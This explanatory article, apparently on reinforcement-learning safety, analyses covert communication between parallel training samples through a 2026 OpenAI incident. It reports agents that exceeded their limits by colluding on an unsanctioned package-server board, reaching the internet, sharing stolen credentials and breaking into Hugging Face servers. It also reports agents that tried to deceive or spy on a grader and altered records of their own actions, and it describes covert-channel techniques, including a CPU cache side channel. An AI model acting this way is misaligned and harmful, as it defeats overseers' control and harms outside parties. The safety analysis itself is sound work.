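# Limiting high-bandwidth communication between parallel samples during reinforcement-learning training

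## What are parallel samples, and when are they meant to be isolated?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. With large language models, developers run hundreds or thousands of these attempts at once. Each attempt is called a *sample*, or *rollout*, and includes everything from the prompt to the final answer, including the model's written reasoning and tool use. Samples that run at the same time are *parallel samples*, whether they work on the same task or different ones.

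Developers usually want each sample to work alone. Limiting high-bandwidth communication between samples means closing or narrowing any route one sample could use to pass another a plan, code or a file. The best-documented failure of this separation appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes agents that had no permitted means of contact but used a shared software server as a message board.

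### One step of training

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, split a training system into three parts: a generator that runs the model, an environment in which the model acts, and a trainer that updates the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. They ran several training jobs on openly available models. One, which trained a version of Qwen3-235B on coding problems, shows roughly what happens in a single step.

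The system draws 32 problems and collects 16 samples for each, 512 in all. Every sample gets at least one *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer in which the model's code and tool calls run. The model reads the problem, then writes out reasoning, runs commands and reads the results until it submits an answer or hits a length limit. A *grader* then gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. For code, the grader can run the submission against a set of tests and count how many pass; for written work, developers may use another language model to judge it. The dataset supplies only the problems, with no worked answers for the model to copy, so the trainer relies on the score.

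The trainer subtracts the average reward for the same problem from each sample's reward to get the sample's group-relative advantage. It then updates the weights to make above-average samples more likely and below-average ones less likely. It sends the new weights to the generator, and the next step begins.

An evaluation runs samples in sandboxes and scores them with a grader, much as training does, but it doesn't update the weights. Training and evaluation often share the same infrastructure, as they did at OpenAI, so a weakness that appears in training can reappear in evaluation.

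Many samples are drawn at once partly because training compares each sample's reward with the average for the same problem. If all sixteen attempts at a problem succeed, or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual number of samples per problem, and 64 for something as hard as writing low-level code for graphics chips.

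Samples are also run in parallel for speed. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating samples takes up to 83.1% of the total running time on reasoning tasks, and that on some tasks the 99th-percentile sample is ten times as long as the median. It also notes that a chip generating text spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so it can extend 64 samples by one word fragment in nearly the time it needs for fewer than eight. Running the samples one after another would therefore waste most of an expensive cluster's capacity.

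The samples do not all start and finish together. To avoid waiting for stragglers, Chen and colleagues launched more samples than they needed and, once they had enough, discarded any that had crashed or were still running. In the Qwen3 job they discarded 60% of the samples, starting about 1,280 for every 512 they kept. They also trained on samples that had begun under weights up to 16 steps old. The cluster can therefore hold samples from different problems and slightly different versions of the model at the same time. A discarded sample isn't used for training, but if it wrote a file to a shared server before it stopped, other samples may still be able to find that file.

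Many more samples than this can run at once. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran 96 to 960 samples at a time. At 960, which exceeded the limits on their hosting account, some sandboxes took an hour to start. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the OpenAI incident on the company's premises, write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one set of cybersecurity evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents.

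### What the samples share

Samples in separate sandboxes still have a lot in common. They usually run on the same or nearly the same weights, so a habit that training has instilled in one is likely to be present in the rest. Samples on the same problem also face the same grading rules, so exploiting a flaw in those rules would raise one sample's reward as much as another's.

Separate sandboxes can still rely on shared services. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run before July 2026 had its own isolated container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI pointed these containers at package mirrors, which are internal servers that fetch and hold copies of software packages from public libraries on the internet. Some workloads could also reach web pages through a shared, centrally controlled cache. Many workloads logged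 in to the package server with the same credential.

OpenAI had sensible reasons for using an internal mirror. It let models install software without contacting the public internet, and it was more reliable. But all the samples could reach the same server. Wijk and colleagues add that Artifactory, the product used, does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another's package downloads before any of them had tried to send a message.

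A developer can work hard to isolate samples from the internet while neglecting to isolate them from each other. In connection with its earlier controls, OpenAI names the risks of uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network, but does not mention traffic between samples. That list may be incomplete, but it fits controls designed mainly to manage access to the internet.

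The same is true outside OpenAI. Sheng and colleagues observe that the environments in which models practise, such as code sandboxes, simulated computers and games, typically run as external programs or shared services, and that response times vary with the queue of requests. So even where samples cannot read each other's files, one sample's workload may delay the responses another receives.

### Isolated samples, subagents and unplanned contact

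OpenAI's August post says that the company intends its agents to remain isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, but that for "some fraction of samples" it turns on features that let agents delegate work and communicate. The post gives no figures, and the first claim is about settings while the second is about samples, so nobody outside the company can work out the proportion. The post is clear, though, that a sample works alone unless the developer has decided otherwise.

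In practice, developers create this kind of isolation by giving each sample its own sandbox and leaving out tools for communicating with other agents. OpenAI says it "did not enable" internet access or communication between agents in many of the environments in its May and June 2026 training runs. Not enabling a feature is a weaker measure than blocking every route that could serve the same purpose, particularly when the sandboxes share services.

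Where OpenAI enables multi-agent features, a model with a large job can start a few *subagents* and give each a part of the work. For example, one might search the documentation while another writes tests. The subagents exchange information through an official collaboration tool. This tool is a *sanctioned channel*, meaning that the developer built it, knows which agents it connects, and expects them to use it for a common task. OpenAI trains its frontier models to work this way and states in its technical report that communication between agents is not a problem in itself.

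Unplanned contact occurs when samples without such a tool find another way to communicate, called an *unsanctioned channel*. In the July 2026 incident, the agents on the message board mostly had separate tasks that nobody had asked them to combine, but Wijk and colleagues found that some agents with identical tasks sought each other out and formed teams. The developer does not control who joins an unsanctioned channel or what they exchange, and may not know that the channel exists.

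Approved and unapproved communication between samples can use much the same technology. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, sets out a new approach built on offline environments. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*, the simulated web inside that environment has its own message board, and agents there can collaborate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that only authorised agents may communicate. Someone reading the traffic on a message board would therefore need to know what the developer had allowed in that run to tell whether it was a breach.

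### Coordination and collusion

*Coordination* means that samples adjust their actions to one another's, whether the effect is good or bad. Subagents coordinate when they divide up a programming job, much as two cooks do when one chops vegetables while the other minds the stove.

*Collusion* is coordination against the interests or instructions of the people in charge. Two pupils who swap answers during an exam are colluding. Swapping may be an efficient way to get the right answers, but it stops the teacher from finding out what each pupil can do alone. A developer who scores samples separately has a similar problem if the samples have pooled their work.

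collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a September 2026 investigation of agents that left posts on a small volunteer-run wiki, uses a slightly different test. Its investigators count agents as colluding when they cooperate to gain an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend. Asking what the developer intended is useful where nobody wrote down a rule against talking. The part about advantage is more awkward. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments which risked failing their own tasks, in order to produce information for the group, and it is hard to say that such an agent was gaining an advantage on *its* task.

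Some cases are borderline under either definition. Wijk and colleagues also saw some agents use the unsanctioned board to look for the intended solutions to their exercises, which was legitimate work done through a forbidden channel. This is certainly coordination. Whether it is also collusion depends on whether working alone was part of the assignment, as it plainly was in an evaluation of what a single agent can do. Using either word doesn't require a view on whether a model has wishes or plans in the human sense, because both describe what samples do and whether the people overseeing them accept it.

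### The other meaning of bandwidth

Engineers who build training systems also worry about bandwidth and communication, and they mean something else. Their concern is the traffic between chips.

In a talk on the AI Engineer site, the speaker describes training as one tightly coupled job that needs a fast network, and sample generation as a fleet of separate serving jobs. The coupling comes from *gradients*, the corrections to the model's weights. When many copies of a model train together, each computes gradients from its own share of the data, then combines them with those from the other copies. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is about 1.3 terabytes, which each group of chips has to send and receive at every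 step. With a step about every ten seconds, that is more than 10^11 bytes per second.

Copies that only generate text don't need this kind of communication, since no copy's output depends on another's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the traffic for a 72-chip group at about 10^6 bytes per second, mostly text going in and out. These estimates are rough, but a gap of five orders of magnitude leaves plenty of room for error. The basic loop therefore gives samples no technical reason to communicate, and a developer can cut every link between them without breaking the training computation.

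Weight updates also use a lot of bandwidth. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the generator sends finished samples to the trainer and the trainer sends back new weights, which are typically much larger. Its method cuts the weight traffic by up to about a hundred times, because fewer than 1% of the values change in a typical update at the numerical precision the generator uses. In a loose sense, the weights do carry information from earlier samples to later ones, because the model learns from the earlier samples. But that information passes through the grader and the trainer, so a sample cannot directly write a message into the weights for another to read.

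Limits on chip traffic therefore do very little to restrict messages between samples. Sarbakysh and Moskvin study such limits as a way for an outside party to confirm that a company is not training a large new model. In their small test cluster, capping traffic between machines at one megabyte per second kept ordinary training from finishing in a reasonable time. At their figure of two bytes per token (a token is a word or part of a word), the same cap would let through half a million tokens per second. By comparison, the agents on OpenAI's message board posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds.

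## Which channels between samples count as high-bandwidth?

The agents on OpenAI's message board exchanged very little data by the standards of a computer network. Wijk and colleagues reproduce one message, in which an agent asks another for details of its research, and the printed part is about 226 characters long. If all of the 70,000 or so messages and files had been that short, five days of traffic would total roughly 16 megabytes, which an early dial-up modem could have carried in that time. The files were presumably longer, so the true total is higher.

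The agents still used the board for joint work that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Whether a channel counts as high-bandwidth therefore depends on whether messages between samples arrive in time to be useful, as well as on bits per second.

### What makes a channel useful

A channel's *capacity* is the number of bits of information it can carry in a given time. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Plain text normally takes eight bits per character, so the 226-character request is about 1,800 bits.

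*Delay* is the time between writing a message and reading it. Samples can share a finished file with a delay of hours, but a conversation needs replies while both parties are still working. The agents on the board adopted signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with one another on shared infrastructure, and a STOP that arrives an hour late can't prevent the interference. How much delay matters also depends on how long a sample lasts. An hour's delay only slows down an agent that runs for three days, but an agent that finishes in ten minutes will never see the reply.

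*Persistence* is whether a message survives the sample that wrote it. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as its founder found it, and the founder passed on a dossier of its research so far. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents arranged for facts about the scoring program to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. Persistence also lets a channel start without any agreement, whereas a signal that vanishes as soon as it is sent needs a partner who is already watching for it. OpenAI found cases in training where an agent left a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system, and agents that later found the note sometimes inferred that other agents were present.

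A discovery spreads further when more agents can read it. On July 10 one agent found 14 exposed logins for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on a board where every other agent could see them. A single board replaces the 719,400 links (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2) needed to connect 1,200 agents to one another individually. The drawback is clutter, since an agent that read everything would get through the equivalent of a short novel every two and a half hours at the board's average posting rate, assuming 226 characters a message.

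That is why it helps to address a message to one reader. The package server had no inboxes, so the agents wrote the recipient's name into the message. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments this way, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator. Everyone else on the board can still read a message addressed this way. But the workaround shows that a service's lack of messaging features gives a developer little assurance, because samples can add addresses to anything that carries text. Adding capacity would be much harder for them.

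### Four kinds of channel

A collaboration tool supplied by the developer rates highly on almost every criterion. Messages arrive quickly and go to a chosen recipient, and one agent can hand another an entire piece of work. However, the tool reaches few readers because it connects only a model and its handful of subagents. Shared memory, a store of notes that several samples can read and add to, is a little slower because a sample sees a new note only when it checks the store, but the notes remain available to later readers. Both channels are high-bandwidth by design, and a developer who wants isolated samples can leave them out.

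Package stores, caches and shared file systems come close to that level if samples can write to them. They can store whole programs for as long as the operator likes, and every sample with a login can access them. OpenAI's agents set up their first board in May 2026 without exploiting a software flaw, because the login that let them install packages also let them leave files.

Tighter rules on a shared store reduce its capacity but may not eliminate it. After OpenAI rebuilt the server and restricted the requests agents could make, the agents moved their notes from the contents of files to the labels around them. A label holds only a sentence or two, while a file can hold a program, but the agents still found ways to share tools and files. Even a service that samples can only read from can carry a little information if it keeps a visible copy of whatever they fetch.

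Outside websites and accounts can hold as much as their owners permit. The developer doesn't control how long a message stays there or who reads it, and the readers may include agents from unrelated training runs or members of the public. OpenAI reports that between July 9 and 13 its agents used another organization's user account to store and stage material, including credentials. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, agents also used obscure websites to communicate with one another. OpenAI could take its own package server offline, as it did on July 5, but it couldn't do the same to other people's websites. These channels matter only if samples can reach the internet, whether or not the developer intended them to.

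Timing and load signals are much fainter. Samples in separate sandboxes often run on the same physical machine, and when one uses the processor or disk heavily, another may notice that its own work slows down. OpenAI tested this through *red-teaming*, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that the company asked agents in separate virtual machines to exchange invented secrets with no network link and no shared writable files, and that they did so through the shared processor. OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), lists "hardware side-channels for communication between agents" among the discoveries.

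Signals sent through a processor do badly on most of the properties above. Sender and receiver must run at the same time on the same machine and share a code, and the signal leaves no record for a later sample to read. In most of its tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them the code, and most of the channels were slow and hard for models to use. But Tom's Hardware cites a 2017 security paper that linked two rented cloud machines through a processor cache, at speeds high enough to carry a remote login session. A developer therefore has to measure a faint channel's speed rather than assume it is slow.

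### How much is a bit a minute?

OpenAI's timeline puts the first message on the rebuilt server at 16:01 UTC on July 8, which is 128 hours before the end of July 13. Wijk and colleagues place the first message in the evening, so the true span may be a few hours shorter. Seventy thousand messages and files over 128 hours is about 550 an hour, or a total of about 58 for each of the 1,200 agents. Activity was very uneven, however. Agents joined in waves and many ran for only part of the period, and the first fifty or so sent over a thousand messages within a few hours.

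Suppose a channel between two samples carried only one bit a minute. In 128 hours it would carry 7,680 bits, or 960 bytes, enough for about four requests as long as the one that Wijk and colleagues print. The table shows how long messages of different sizes would take at this rate and at two faster ones, assuming eight bits per character.

| Message | Bits | At 1 bit a minute | At 1 bit a second | At 100 bits a second |
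|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a four-option question | 2 | 2 minutes | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| A 16-character password | 128 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| The 226-character request | 1,808 | 30 hours | 30 minutes | 18 seconds |
| A 10,000-character program | 80,000 | 56 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 70,000 messages of 226 characters | 127 million | 241 years | 4 years | 15 days |

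At one bit a minute, samples could not develop software together. They would need eight weeks to send one modest program, and more time to report a bug in it. The large projects on OpenAI's board depended on agents sharing tools, testing them, and posting the results for hundreds of others to build on.

A password or a short answer, however, can be sent in an afternoon. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example of the sort of note it saw in training, in which an agent supplies the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. The full note is 44 characters and would take about six hours to send. The answer alone, the number 42, would take 16 minutes.

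The slow channel is more useful than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, English text needs far fewer than eight bits per character. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit of information per letter, because the preceding letters make each one so predictable. With ideal compression, 960 bytes could therefore hold about 1,500 words of prose. Second, samples that run on the same weights might not even need prose, since they are likely to interpret a hint in the same way. I would not put a number on the second effect, and 1,500 words in five days is still very slow communication for a software project.

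Samples can also pass a secret on. If every sample that knows a 128-bit password sends it to one that doesn't, the number that know it doubles every two hours and eight minutes, and all 1,200 have it in less than a day. This calculation is idealized, because a signal between samples on one machine can't reach a sample on another unless something moves samples between machines. Still, we can't tell much from a cap on each link about how far a short secret can eventually travel.

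A low-bandwidth channel may also be enough to pass a password, and if that password opens a shared account, the samples then have a high-bandwidth channel. The logins that agents posted in July were at most a few dozen characters each, and some opened accounts that could store files. Limiting bandwidth therefore protects much better against shared research than against shared secrets.

### Measuring a channel nobody designed

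Computer security researchers have studied this problem for half a century under the name *covert channels*. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973 for channels that a system's designers never intended to carry information. The usual worry was that a program with access to military secrets would signal them to a program without access. The sender and receiver were cooperating, as two colluding samples would be, so the methods are a reasonable fit here.

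To find the channels, an analyst can use a technique Richard Kemmerer published in 1983. The analyst makes a table of everything programs share, such as files, locks and processor time, and marks which operations can change each item and which can detect the change. Anything one program can change and another can detect is a possible channel. The analyst then works out how often the sender could change it and how often the receiver would misread the change.

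Those two numbers give the capacity. Take the simplest case, where each signal is a 0 or a 1 and the receiver is equally likely to misread either. If the sender makes *r* signals a minute and the receiver misreads a fraction *p* of them, the capacity in bits a minute is

C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(p) measures the uncertainty that the errors introduce. With no errors, H(p) is zero and each signal carries a full bit. When the receiver is wrong half the time, H(p) is one and the capacity is zero, because the receiver would do just as well by guessing.

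Suppose the sender makes one signal a minute and the receiver misreads one in ten. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each signal carries 0.53 bits, and the 128 hours carry about 510 bytes instead of 960. A developer might add random delays until the receiver misreads four in ten. Each signal then carries only 0.03 bits, for a total of 28 bytes. That is still enough for the 16-character password, which would take a little over three days to send.

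A channel's capacity is an upper bound on how much information agents can send through it. Approaching that bound takes long messages and a well-designed code, and the agents in OpenAI's tests mostly needed help to use these channels at all. Red-teaming gives a lower bound, since it shows how much the tested models managed to send, and stronger models may send more. A developer with both figures would know roughly how far current models fall short of the theoretical limit.

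The formula does not help with channels the analyst has not listed. OpenAI knew its agents could reach the package server but did not expect them to use it to communicate.

### Is there a threshold?

No AI developer or researcher appears to have published a threshold, in bits per second, above which communication between samples counts as high-bandwidth. In its public statements, OpenAI instead focuses on whether communication is permitted. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes teams of OpenAI's strongest models trying to contact agents that the company means to keep separate from them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI treats any communication outside permitted channels, however small, as a failure of containment. In its technical report, OpenAI does grade unauthorized communication by content, and treats sharing data with other agents as more significant than other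 unauthorized contact.

A published rule that explicitly limits high-bandwidth communication between parallel samples is also hard to find. The most likely place for one is the guidelines for reinforcement-learning training that OpenAI issued on September 29, 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes their containment advice: attack the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and every service the model could touch, including the internet cache, and close any gaps. Such a limit would fit there, but the summary mentions neither the limit nor a figure.

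Permission is a workable test for a tool that a developer can switch on and off. It is less helpful for samples that share a processor, because they will always affect one another's speed a little, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The US Department of Defense set limits for covert channels in its 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The Orange Book called a channel "high" above 100 bits a second, about the speed of many older computer terminals, and considered less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings. OpenAI's message board would have counted as high, since it ran at about 275 bits a second if its messages averaged 226 characters.

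The Orange Book's lower figure, one bit a second, suits samples less well, because a 128-bit password would cross in about two minutes. Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang argued in 1994 that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger for this reason, and proposed that analysts also ask how long a short message of a given size would take to send. To keep the password from getting through during a 128-hour run, the channel would have to carry less than one bit an hour.

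## What happened when isolated samples found a shared channel?

OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's package server in May 2026, during training. OpenAI wiped the board in early July while repairing the server. Within three days, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up another, and many of them later broke into Hugging Face.

Almost all the public information about the training stage comes from OpenAI. The evaluation stage has had some outside scrutiny, in the report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

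### A note about a missing file

The training board grew out of tasks that agents could not finish. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent worked on the problem for a long time and tried to make the package server fetch outside material. This failed, but it happened to leave a file on the server.

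Four days later an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on the server asking anyone who found the file to upload it. It did not expect much from the note, adding "but likely no" when it considered the idea in the reasoning that OpenAI published.

On May 13 other agents exploring the server found notes like these and began to add their own. By May 26 agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly through tips from the board. Conversation seems to have developed more slowly. OpenAI dates the first confirmed two-way exchange between agents on a second package server to June 17, five weeks after the request for the protein file.

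### Three missed warnings

OpenAI staff came across the agents' activity three times before the July evaluations began. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

The next warning came from ExploitGym, an evaluation that used the same server. Each of its 898 tasks tests hacking skill by naming a software flaw that the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. On June 26, agents working on these tasks gained administrator access to the package server. Wijk and colleagues read the transcript of the first agent believed to have done so, and it shows the agent discovering a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another.

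On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about an agent scanning the internal network. According to OpenAI, the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The alarm may not have seemed urgent because a test of hacking skill is bound to set off some security alarms. The agents kept sharing commands, results and credentials for another week, until the volume of their traffic crashed the server late on July 4.

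The investigation that opened on July 5 found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a clean copy on July 6. This repair also deleted the agents' messages, but only incidentally, because the leaders in charge of the response did not realize there was a message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

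The first press accounts differ from OpenAI's later, fuller report. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), covering an August talk by OpenAI executives, reports that the company discovered the messages and shut down the operation in early July. OpenAI's report, published three weeks later, shows that some staff had known about the messages since May.

### The board returns during evaluations

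Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, and the earliest that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC. Agents reached an outside website about three hours later, and by the following afternoon they were leaving each other messages again.

The agent that started the main board had an impossible task, because it had to exploit a bug whose output the rest of the program discarded. While looking for another way to get the flag, it noticed that it could create directories on the package server. Seven hours later, at about 23:00 on July 8 according to Wijk and colleagues, it used a directory name to ask for help. OpenAI's timeline gives an earlier first message, which may be one of the directories the agent had created as a test.

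Other agents had already started a smaller board that afternoon, using a different feature of the same server. The founder didn't know about it. So agents found two ways around the new restrictions within hours of each other, apparently independently.

Three hours after the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the founder's board, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Within the first hour, one agent suggested a way to work out the flags without exploiting any software, and another later confirmed that it worked.

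The grader OpenAI used did not check how the agents had obtained their flags, so at this point they could have submitted them and passed. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check. One agent that had seen its flag too early described itself as "poisoned" because it expected the grader to disqualify it. The agents spent the following days trying to deceive a safeguard that didn't exist, which OpenAI says did nothing to improve their scores.

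The board helped this mistake spread. On July 9 the founder told its successor, the agent that received its dossier, that the grader was strict. The successor, which had a larger budget, became the board's main coordinator and organized much of its work around that belief. Agents working separately could have made the same error, since they could all read the same paper, but some might simply have submitted the flag.

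### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The intrusion began on the morning of July 9, when the founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might contain useful information and asked whether anyone on the board had credentials. Another agent looked for credentials and found working ones the next day. Early on July 11, the same agent discovered how to make a Hugging Face server return files that should have been private.

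A second agent reproduced the discovery and posted its results. A third dropped its own project, sent an alert and created an area of the board for the new work. That afternoon a fourth agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. From July 8 to 13, about 700 of the board's 1,200 agents took part, a lower share because many agents arrived or finished at other times. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% found and used the board.

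Direct orders only partly explain the rush to join. Most agents appear to have joined because they read about the discovery and thought it might be useful to them. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labor and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Each agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully.

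The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Many agents stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the break-in three days later.

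OpenAI did not begin to investigate until July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. Also on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found code and secret keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access.

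### Dividing up the work

Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's posts from July 7 to 13 by type, mostly according to their opening words:

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

About half of these posts shared information or ideas, and a quarter asked for something. Only 5% were mainly about coordination. The categories are rough, but the samples seem to have used the board mostly as a shared notebook.

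The files took up most of the space. The board limited the length of each entry, so agents posted their files in about 973,000 pieces. The pieces that Wijk and colleagues print are roughly 200 characters long. If the others are similar, the files would total nearly 200 megabytes, compared with about 16 megabytes for 70,000 messages of 226 characters.

Agents often specialized. Some looked for security flaws, some searched for credentials and others handed out work. The main coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning agents to different lines of research. It made about 10% of all assignments, but its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as other coordinators took over during the Hugging Face attack.

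The coordinator's influence went beyond its own messages, because agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. As a result, 9 of the 30 randomly chosen agents had work that traced back to it. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%, so even at the high end, about half the agents would have had no work from the coordinator.

Some of the board's customs developed by trial and error. On the evening of July 9 an agent created a mailbox for itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own because the main list had become too long to read easily. This second mailbox received a few messages, a later agent copied the format, and the practice spread.

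### Agents that risked their own tasks

The grader ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch its own work being graded. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that would report to the board when grading began. The script could interfere with grading and cause that agent to fail, and the agent would never see the result.

Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on July 9, and a few sent back signs that the grader had run. The coordinator later assigned other agents to recruit more volunteers. On July 11 one volunteer, with help from a dozen or more agents, reported the beginning of the command that started the grader. The agent that first proposed the idea deleted its own script minutes before submitting because it had decided that the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

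Other experiments were riskier for the agents that ran them. Some agents volunteered to shut down the program they were supposed to exploit, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. One agent agreed to try, then asked to wait two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, because it had already spoiled its own chances and the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent's reasoning suggests it gave in, but the researchers could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

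In another case, an agent offered to test whether it could restart its own sandbox. It announced the test and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that took the board's help while avoiding work for the group. But the volunteers may not have given up much. Many had almost used up their budgets, and many believed the grader would fail them anyway. One agent that still had a large budget worried about ending its run early, and agreed only after others pressed it.

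### Conflicts and refusals

The agents sometimes worked together poorly. OpenAI published a complaint that one agent's programs were clogging a shared queue and that this agent had ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that asked others to leave a file alone, then found that somebody had changed it. Another announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless anyone objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

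Sometimes the rules did work. One team had agreed that a single agent would look after a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent did not respond, a teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later returned and thanked the teammate.

On July 13 an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents published keys that day and sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one reader appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

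Agents rarely refused on ethical grounds. One identified the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart the company's servers. A third had gained access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, although it was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. The email was never sent.

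No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided reporting was not part of their task, while others saw no way to report the attack and did not look for one.

Messages from other agents could also weaken an agent's objections. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused after writing that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

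### Limits of the investigation

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company set the dates they could cover, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. Their remit excluded the training runs in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

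The researchers learned more because the investigation ran longer than the two days OpenAI originally planned. Even after the second visit, they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, by OpenAI's estimate. After the third visit, they had transcripts covering over 90% of activity on the main board, and only then did they learn that some agents had altered parts of the records of their own actions. To test their final collection, they traced 100 random messages and could link 99 of them to an agent.

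Nobody could read all of this material in the time available, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers checked what they could, but they could not rule out deliberate deception. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the labels for the agents' goals.

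A more basic problem is that nobody has published a run in which the same agents attempted the same tasks without a shared channel. The outside researchers could not do one because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident. Comparing agents that found the board with agents that didn't would not isolate the channel's effect, because agents with harder tasks or larger budgets were more likely to find the board.

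The board almost certainly made the intrusion larger and faster, but the surviving evidence leaves it much less clear how far a single agent would have got alone. On May 13 an agent in training tried an exposed Hugging Face login while looking for a file, so a single agent could take at least the first step. But when an experiment ends an agent's run, the result is useful only if another agent can read it. It is also hard to see how hundreds of agents could have joined the attack within hours if each had needed to find the way in for itself. Wijk and colleagues point out that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal, which they never reached during the period studied.

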